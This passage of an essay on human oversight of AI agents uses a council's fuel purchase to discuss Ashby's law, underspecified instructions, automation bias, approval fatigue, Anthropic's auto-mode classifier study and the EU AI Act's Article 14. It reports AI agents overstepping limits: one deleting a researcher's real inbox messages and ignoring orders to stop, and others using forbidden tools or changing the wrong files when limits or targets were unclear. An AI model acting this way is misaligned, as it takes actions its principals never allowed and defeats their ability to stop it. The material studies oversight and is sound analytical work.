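The process gulf, the difference between how a person and an AI system do the same job, also arises in buying fuel. A human buyer might phone merchants one at a time and give the local one a last chance to match the best price. An agent might write to forty merchants at once and rank their replies by score. If the officer asks for "a last chance for the local merchant", the agent's process may have no natural point for one.

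Terry and colleagues suggest that a "surrogate process" could bridge the gulf. The AI system first produces its output as usual. A second system takes the original request and the output and works out a simpler procedure that would give the same result. The person can read and edit this procedure, and the AI system uses the edited version to produce a new output. In one system they describe, a user asks for a program in ordinary language. The system writes the code, then derives pseudocode from it, which describes the program's steps in something close to English. When the user changes a line of the pseudocode, the system rewrites the code to match.

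A surrogate process is more useful than an explanation because editing it changes the result. The council's officer might receive a one-page procedure for requesting offers, dropping merchants who can't deliver within 48 hours and choosing the cheapest of the rest, and could add a line about the local merchant. But the procedure is a reconstruction, and Terry and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reproduce the output exactly. Even an exact match wouldn't show that the agent had reasoned this way. A surrogate process also suits work that a machine can quickly repeat. A signed contract can't be regenerated in seconds the way code can, so the officer would have to edit the procedure during a trial run in September.

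### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety, from cybernetics (the study of regulation and communication in animals and machines), sets a limit on what a controller with few responses can achieve. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) explains it with a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance picks a row. A regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The goal is to keep the outcome the same whichever row comes up. If no outcome appears twice in any column, a regulator with *c* columns facing *r* rows can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than *r*/*c* kinds. For example, a photographer whose twenty subjects all need different exposure and distance settings needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

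Ashby also states the law in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A choice among *n* equally likely options has an entropy of log₂ *n* bits, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3. In this form, the law is:

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(regulator)

The proof is short. Let *D* be the disturbances, *R* the regulator's moves and *E* the outcomes, and let H(*X*|*Y*) be the uncertainty about *X* that remains when *Y* is known. The condition on the table becomes H(*E*|*R*) ≥ H(*D*|*R*), which means that if the regulator's move is fixed, the outcomes are at least as uncertain as the disturbances. Then:

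- H(*D*) + H(*R*|*D*) = H(*R*) + H(*D*|*R*), because both sides equal the joint entropy of *D* and *R*;
- H(*R*) + H(*D*|*R*) ≤ H(*R*) + H(*E*|*R*), by the condition;
- H(*R*) + H(*E*|*R*) ≤ H(*R*) + H(*E*), because knowing *R* can't increase the average uncertainty about *E*.

Rearranging gives H(*E*) ≥ H(*D*) + H(*R*|*D*) − H(*R*). The simpler formula describes the best case, where the disturbance determines the regulator's move, so H(*R*|*D*) is zero. A regulator that moves at random has plenty of variety but achieves nothing, because its moves carry no information about the disturbance.

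The condition on the table often does not hold, which makes the regulator's task easier, because the world absorbs some disturbances unaided. Thick walls, for example, keep a school warm through a short cold spell. Ashby allows for this by subtracting a further term, *K*, from the right-hand side. The law also gives only a minimum, since a regulator with enough variety may still use it badly.

The law of requisite variety follows from arithmetic, so no invention can overturn it, but applying it requires someone to decide what counts as a disturbance. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls the way of counting disturbances the key assumption in real applications. The law is still applied to AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and lists requisite variety as one of its four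 conditions. The others are the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and parts whose goals fit together well enough.

### Counting bits in the council's purchase

Suppose the council's agent makes 400 choices over the winter, each among 8 options, about whom to contact, what to offer and when to accept. If the options are equally likely and the choices are independent, each choice has an entropy of 3 bits, for a total of 1,200 bits. The officer's only contact with the agent that winter is through 20 approval prompts.

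A yes-or-no answer carries the most information, 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. If the officer says yes with probability *p*, each answer carries an average of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits. At 97%, this is about 0.19 bits, so 20 answers carry about 4. Approval rates can be nearly this high in practice. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 93% from Anthropic for its coding agent.

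| What is counted | Bits |
|---|---|
| 400 choices among 8 options | 1,200 |
| 20 approvals, yes half the time | 20 |
| 20 approvals, yes 93% of the time | about 7 |
| 20 approvals, yes 97% of the time | about 4 |

If we treat the agent's choices as the disturbances and the officer's answers as the regulator, and the law's conditions hold, at least 1,180 of the 1,200 bits remain in the outcome. The approvals can't pick out the purchase the council wants from so many possible ones. If the purchase suits the council, the reason must lie mostly in the September instructions, the model's training, the provider's default settings or luck.

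The council may still have control. The figure of 1,200 bits is too high if the agent strongly favours some options, and many of its choices, such as which merchant to email first, won't matter to anyone. Counting bits also leaves out their importance, since a single refusal could prevent a ruinous contract. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) makes a related criticism of Ashby's law, which is that it treats information about large-scale and small-scale features alike and so doesn't account for how useful a small amount of information can be at the right scale.

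More importantly, the council can leave the regulating to something else. Ashby distinguishes the regulator, which counters disturbances, from a controller that only sets the target. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control of the outcome without dealing with any disturbances. One of Ashby's examples is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. Each correction is one bit, up or down. An owner who uses, say, 1,000 bits of selection to make a thermostat gets all 36,500 corrections made, an amplification of about 36 times. The extra information comes from the bath, whose temperature the thermostat senses without the owner's help.

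The bit count is therefore a good argument against relying on approvals, but a poor one against delegating. The officer needs a way to distinguish every target the council might care about, not a way to dictate 400 choices. If "modest" could mean any of eight percentages, settling which one takes 3 bits, and the officer could do it by typing one number. A coarse interface is adequate even for a very complex machine if the machine regulates well and the interface can express the right target. The third premise of the 2022 argument is true only when one of these conditions fails.

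### Inferring an aim and having permission to pursue it

The best objection to worrying about expressiveness is that a capable model can infer whatever the instructions leave out. People do this constantly. A caretaker told to "sort out the heating" knows this means getting it to work, though the instruction doesn't say so. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification, the omission of details the listener needs, as a common feature of human language. In the building task studied in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), human participants rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on an assumption about what it meant.

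Information theory supports the objection. If *T* is the target and *S* is the information the person and the machine share, an efficient instruction needs to carry only about H(*T*|*S*) bits, the uncertainty about the target that remains given *S*. A model trained on thousands of council contracts may already have the information that "modest" usually means about 5%.

But a model may fail to infer what this council means. Yang and colleagues found that models reliably met 41.1% of the requirements that prompts left out. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. The requirement to supply the care home first if snow closes the roads is also conditional. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the more capable ones inferred missing requirements better, so these rates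 have probably risen.

However, even a perfect guess about what someone wants isn't permission to do it. Suppose the councillors have complained about rising costs, and the agent correctly infers that they would like to fix the price for three years, but they have approved a budget for only one winter. If the agent signs a three-year contract, it makes a decision that belonged to the councillors, who might have wanted to debate it, consult residents or leave it to the next council. The agent doesn't need explicit permission for every detail, and the officer would reasonably expect it to choose the wording of its emails. Permission matters most for spending, lasting commitments and other people's interests, where whoever makes the decision has to answer for it.

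Ji and colleagues based their test of coding agents on a standard model of computer access control, in which authorising an action depends on who is acting, what they want to do, to which object and in what environment. They kept the actor fixed and varied how clearly an instruction conveyed the other three. The test covered 69 kinds of software maintenance, such as deleting old files, with 32 versions of each instruction. Depending on the agent, 27% to 46% of all runs changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Among runs in which the agent acted, the rate was 56% to 68%.

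Unclear targets caused the most problems. When the instruction named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe and correct, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate and acted on it. They were only slightly more cautious when the stakes were higher, acting in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread to shared or live systems. Ji and colleagues used fairly small models with confirmation switched off, so the figures don't predict how often a supervised agent would make such mistakes.

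Huang and colleagues tested somewhat stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in 20,160 runs. In some versions of each task, they left out the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent could do. The results differed greatly:

| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% |
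| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

Forgetting to state a limit is probably harder to notice than forgetting to state the goal, because the work still gets done and looks fine. The 4.7% partly reflects the design of the test, which deliberately put forbidden tools within the agents' reach, and it would be unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody told it. But the result shows why a good record of finishing tasks is weak evidence that an agent has inferred its limits.

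Research agents make a less dangerous version of the same mistake. To see what real users omit, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, compared the first and final versions of questions that three junior researchers put to such an agent. In 176 pairs, the final question contained information missing from the first. The first version lacked the scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of these pairs, the precise terms in 37%, and the user's preferences about the answer in 33%. When Wen and colleagues removed such details from test questions, the agents' reports met the users' needs less well. Their citations were about as accurate as before, so checking them would have done little to reveal the problem. The agents also took their search terms less from the question and more from what they had apparently learned in training.

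Agents often don't ask about the gaps. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models questions such as "Who was the president?", which doesn't specify a year. Most models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When asked simply to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of them. Stating an assumption and carrying on isn't a reliable substitute for asking. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues tested, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed anything missing, perhaps because agents noticed only the worst gaps.

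Developers can train agents to ask for clarification. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions, and about 84% of the time it correctly judged whether it needed to ask. How often a model asks also depends on the software around it. Ji and colleagues found that the same small model asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs in one coding program and 10.5% in another, and they suspect that the first made asking easier. Other ways of conveying intentions may also help. In *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Bhatt and Mayer propose combining speech, gesture and gaze, but they haven't yet tested the combination.

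Asking questions helps an agent less when its instructions omit limits than when they omit the goal. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked a question had received complete instructions. When the goal was missing, the success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the limits were missing, it would have risen only from zero to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked in those cases. An agent can usually tell that it lacks a goal, but it has no obvious sign that a limit was left out. The council should therefore write down its limits, even if it trusts the agent to work out much of the rest.

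### Who decides in coding sessions

In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, such as the general approach and what would count as finished. They left the agent most of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and which programming language to use. The agent took about 8 actions per instruction when users kept more than 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when they left it more than 80% of the decisions about what to do.

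This division roughly matches Ashby's distinction between setting a target and regulating. It suggests that people can direct an agent without being able to do its work themselves, and the study's results for people outside software support this. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations achieved verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. A session counted as a verified success if an AI model judged that the user had got what they wanted and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. This may be because managers are good at directing others, or because they are more likely to tell the agent when they are satisfied.

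Knowledge of the task made a larger difference. In the study's example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce would count as an expert at that task. Users rated as novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

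These comparisons adjust for the kind and estimated value of the work, but they may still exaggerate the effect of knowledge. The AI model rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

The findings suggest that a council officer who knows about heating oil would direct the agent better than one who knows about computers. That officer would think to mention that the school's tank holds only three weeks' supply, or that lorries can't reach the care home in snow. But unlike many software users, the officer can't test the result within minutes.

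## Checking and stopping a machine

Overseeing a machine means detecting its faults and acting on them in time. If an overseer notices a fault with probability *d* and then prevents the damage with probability *a*, oversight works with probability *d* × *a*. An officer who notices 80% of bad fuel contracts but can refuse only half of those before the agent signs will prevent 40% of all the bad contracts.

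Formal sign-off only records that somebody with authority approved an action. Auditors and courts need such records, but the records can be complete even when *d* is close to zero. The council could file a signed approval for every contract, and nobody could tell from the signatures whether the officer had read any of the contracts.

Even an attentive overseer may be unable to stop a machine. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. Both instructions were only text for the agent to interpret. A stop control is more dependable if separate software enforces it, whatever the agent does.

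More of the research concerns *d*, the chance of noticing a fault. It identifies three main reasons people miss faults in machines they are supposed to watch: they trust the machine too much, their attention fades, and they lose the skills needed to judge its work.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The bias leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

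In the classic experiment from aviation research, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 students, half of whom had the computer's help. The students who had only the flight instruments did better.

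*Automation*, a report on research of this kind, found that the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. It also found that people made the omission errors because they had an aid, not because they were complacent in general. An aid can therefore raise average performance while making people worse at catching its mistakes, which is an overseer's job.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found the same problem with supposed AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,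 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI system, and a product on sale would presumably make fewer mistakes. But experience protected the radiologists only partly, so the council can't rely on it to protect an officer fully.

Researchers have since studied automation bias in people using language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that gave AI-trained doctors either error-free or erroneous advice, which they were free to ignore. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, reports that physicians in a randomised study with an advanced language model showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also a review, describes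 a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice made participants much less accurate than people working alone. The review adds that explanations of the AI's reasoning don't consistently help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

There is also some contrary evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot helped prepare real consultations. Doctors' notes were almost indistinguishable from notes written without the chatbot, so the doctors had apparently not just adopted its text. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but the comparison didn't test what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong. Training may also reduce automation bias. In the simulation in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence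 Risk Estimates*, more advanced radiology trainees had much lower odds of this bias, though the sample was only 20 residents.

### Loss of vigilance and loss of skill

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and reported the rare occasions when it jumped a double step. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. The task required no expertise, and the volunteers had no machine's advice to defer to.

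A good agent creates much the same conditions. If one contract in five is bad, an officer has a reason to read every one and gets plenty of practice spotting bad ones. If only one in a thousand is bad, the officer could work for years without finding any.

Operators who rely on automation can also gradually lose skills. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual handling held up fairly well, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. A supervisor needs these mental skills most, because even someone who can still fly the plane has to notice when to take over.

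With AI systems, the worry is mostly about the future. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* discusses the long-term risk that doctors who rely on AI will gradually have fewer opportunities to practise diagnosis, though most of the people interviewed for the study did not fear losing their clinical autonomy. Similarly, after five winters without haggling, the council's officer could still phone a merchant but might not recognise a bad delivery clause. Overseers have a harder problem still when the machine's work is beyond anyone's understanding, so that they never had the skill in the first place.

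### How people supervise a coding agent

The largest body of data on how people supervise agents in practice comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) divided the agent's work into turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

People who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the rate was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving every action and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

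This is plausible, but the figures are also consistent with less careful supervision. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent at a prompt, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise even if people paid less attention overall. People also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample that Claude itself sorted, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study counted how often people stepped in, not how many faults they missed, so it can't provide a value for *d*.

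The longest unattended runs grew longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users had doubled. These times are short compared with the eight days that Anthropic's agents later spent working on an operating system.

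The agent also stopped to ask for clarification. It did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic considers these questions an important kind of oversight but acknowledges that Claude may not ask them at the right moments.

Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement.

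The findings also come from one provider and mostly concern software work. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the trend may reflect people gradually discovering that they could change this setting. A council officer who can't test a fuel contract the way a programmer tests code has less reason to copy what experienced programmers do.

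### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions tend to stop reading what they approve, a problem developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% by August 2026.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 proposed actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. People evidently do refuse things when the question is worth thinking about. The gap reflects more than attention, though, because a plan contains more to disagree with and is easy to change before work begins. This difference in rejection rates is one reason some designers want to move review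 from actions to plans.

Other research suggests why people approve prompts without checking them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the reports, and the prompts were uninformative in 31, with some overlap. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing what it will do to files.

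Better prompts might therefore help, and Yan's experiment gives some idea of how much. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Each prompt described the action in plain language. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

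People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model had flagged. The model flagged all seven, but this group blocked only 53.9% of them. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people more likely to refuse.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on each action individually. Yan had to recruit additional people for this group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

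Approving an extra action isn't always a lapse. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action individually, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have thought it a good idea. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. A person who reads a proposal and likes it is in control, even if they hadn't asked for it. But participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least.

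### People and a classifier on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between human reviewers and an automatic one. The company's "auto mode" replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response, without ever running anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the classifier the same commands.

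The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
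| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. Testers were less effective where a backup was needed, refusing only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

Testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This resembles Mackworth's result, though testers who got through that many prompts may also have been faster and less careful.

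The study's strengths are that the sample was large, the testers didn't know what to look for, and both reviewers judged the same commands. Its main weakness is that the testers had nothing to lose, because they were working in a test environment on somebody else's project. A developer whose own files were at risk would probably look harder, but the study doesn't show how much harder. It also measured how people review when prompts come one after another during other work, so the 13.6% figure is weak evidence of how an officer would do when spending an hour on one contract.

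Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that rarely waits for a person gets more done and is easier to sell. According to the same announcement, business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code), and the mode makes models built for long tasks more practical to use. Anthropic also commissioned the study, published it to justify a change in its default settings, and compared its product favourably with a competitor's in the same article. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the gap between 143 and 937 is too large for a few favourable choices to explain. But an independent group should repeat the study with people working on their own projects.

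Anthropic's other evidence is more mixed. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an earlier test, the classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote then that it was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

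The independent developer Willison accepts that constant approval requests won't produce safe behaviour and thinks auto mode is better, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an optional preview that reduced risk without eliminating it. In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans. The product's documentation, *Permission modes*, says that recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organisations set up to handle protected health data. It also warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

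### An agent that takes 5,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions over a long job, and 5 of them are dangerous. If a reviewer catches each dangerous action with probability *p*, the expected number caught is 5*p*. If the catches are also independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through is 1 − *p*⁵. Anthropic's figures give the following results:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Expected catches out of 5 | Chance that at least one gets through |
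|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average in the August study | 13.6% | 0.68 | over 99.9% |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.25 | over 99.9% |
| Classifier, August study | 89% | 4.45 | 44% |
| Classifier, 52 real cases | 83% | 4.15 | 61% |

The 5% rate is probably more realistic for a person here, because nearly all of the 5,000 prompts would come after the fiftieth. At that rate, a person would catch an average of one dangerous action in every four such jobs. Yan's participants took about 8 seconds per prompt when they approved everything, and at that pace 5,000 prompts would take about 11 hours.

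The classifier does far better, but it still lets at least one dangerous action through in roughly half of such jobs. It would also block about 20 harmless actions at the 0.4% rate. Its misses may not be independent, since one misunderstanding about the job could affect all five dangerous actions. The expected number of catches would stay the same, but the misses would be concentrated in fewer jobs.

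The expected number of catches also gives every dangerous action the same weight, however much harm it would do. If four of the five would delete a draft that the council can restore from a backup, and the fifth would sign a ruinous contract, then catching four is excellent if they include the contract and nearly worthless if they don't.

### Whether handing over approval preserves control

There is a good case for the classifier under the tracking condition. Nearly everyone who uses an agent has a reason not to lose their files, and in Anthropic's study the classifier's decisions responded to that reason much better than the testers' did. A reviewer who gives the same answer whether or not there is a reason to refuse adds almost nothing to tracking. Delegating the review need not mean giving up control, just as using Ashby's thermostat does not.

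Someone who clicks through hundreds of prompts hardly meets the tracing condition, even though their name is on every approval. But a person might meet it by choosing the classifier, knowing roughly how often it fails, because they chose the method, as Fischer and Ravizza's coin-tosser did. Anthropic made a related argument in February that effective oversight doesn't require approving every action, but does require being able to intervene when it matters. Not having to answer 5,000 prompts also gives an officer time to read five contracts.

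The first objection is that the classifier may not track the council's reasons. Its default rules come from the provider and cover general dangers such as irreversible deletion. They don't include the council's wish to buy locally, or its refusal to commit to more than one winter, unless somebody at the council has written these down. Even then, the classifier can misjudge what people have authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its earlier test, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

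Tracing also becomes harder once auto mode is the default. A user who never changed the setting hasn't chosen the method as the coin-tosser did, and may not know that the classifier misses anything. Because the documentation advises against replacing review with auto mode on sensitive operations, the user may take the blame for a missed action they never saw, which would put them in Elish's moral crumple zone. The provider's engineers understand the classifier but know nothing about the council's schools, so there may again be no one person who meets both requirements of tracing.

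According to the documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, though Claude still asks questions when the user's instructions rely on it doing so. In February, Anthropic had described such questions as an important kind of oversight. A user in auto mode has fewer prompts to answer and is likely to get fewer questions, so they have fewer chances to notice that Claude has misunderstood them.

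A classifier seems suited to reviewing frequent, recoverable actions that nearly everyone would judge the same way. Approval prompts gave people so little control over these actions that handing them to a classifier loses hardly any, and it probably prevents more damage. A classifier seems unsuited to decisions that belong to the principal, because however accurate it is, it can't give the councillors' consent to a three-year contract. The council could reasonably let a classifier review its agent's emails and requests for prices, and reserve the contracts for the officer. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For tracing to hold, someone at the council would also have to know how often the classifier fails and have accepted that rate on the council's behalf.

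### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. A fuel-buying agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but the article is still the most detailed legal statement of what an overseer should be able to do.

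According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means of halting it "in a safe state". The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

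The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a recent amendment postponed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending regulation sets a date of 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for those classified as part of a regulated product. Older systems are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

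Critics argue that the article relies on people to do something they do badly. HumanXAI (2026) reports an analysis by Melanie Fink, citing evidence that cognitive limits and automation bias make human oversight much less effective. The duty to enable awareness of automation bias is especially open to this objection. Very experienced radiologists presumably knew that a computer could be wrong, but wrong suggestions still cut their correct ratings by nearly half. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that this duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a warning on the screen won't give more time to a tired officer who has forty contracts to approve by five o'clock.

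For remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, an especially sensitive use, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify each identification separately. A second reviewer adds little if *d* is low for each person. For example, two reviewers who each independently caught 13.6% of faults would together catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%, and fewer if the same things misled both. The figure is only an illustration, because checking a face is a very different task from approving a command.

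The criticism is fair as applied to the duty of awareness, but less fair as applied to Article 14 as a whole. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so it avoids the mistake that Anthropic warned lawmakers against in February. It requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and a design that nobody could oversee effectively would arguably break that rule, however many warnings it displayed. It also allows providers to build oversight measures into the system, which could include a classifier that filters out routine actions so that people can concentrate on the rest.

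The duties about overriding and stopping concern *a*, and providers can meet them with engineering. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a practical guide, notes that people won't use an override if they have to go through a second team to reach it. It also treats halting in a safe state as a different engineering problem from stopping execution. If the council's agent has cancelled the old supplier but not yet signed with the new one, stopping it leaves the care home without a supplier. A safe stop would keep the old contract in force until the new one was signed.

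Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch faults. A provider or a council could measure how many they catch using the method of Anthropic's August study. It could put known faults in front of the people who will do the job, under ordinary working conditions and both early and late in the day, and count how many they stop. It could repeat the test whenever the provider updates the system.

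## Control over machines more capable than the people directing them

Testing overseers with planted faults works only if somebody can tell a fault from good work. Telling them apart gets harder as machines become more capable than the people directing them. People may not understand what the machine has done, or may understand it too slowly to act. They may also understand it in time but approve because the machine has changed what they want.

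Chin and colleagues consider a loop of sensing, deciding and acting necessary for control. People who can't follow a machine's work can no longer sense what it is doing, and those who can't keep up with it act too late. If the machine has shaped what people want, the loop may work perfectly but serve goals they didn't really set.

Discussions of "loss of control" are often about failing to constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues ask instead whether people can still get what they care about. In their example, a farmer who can't cook stays hungry after a great harvest. On this view, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and AI far below superintelligence can cause the loss. The council might lose all influence over its agent and still keep the school warm through a standing order with a merchant. It might also direct the agent perfectly and find that other buyers' machines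 have bid the price of oil above its budget.

### Proofs that people have verified but not understood

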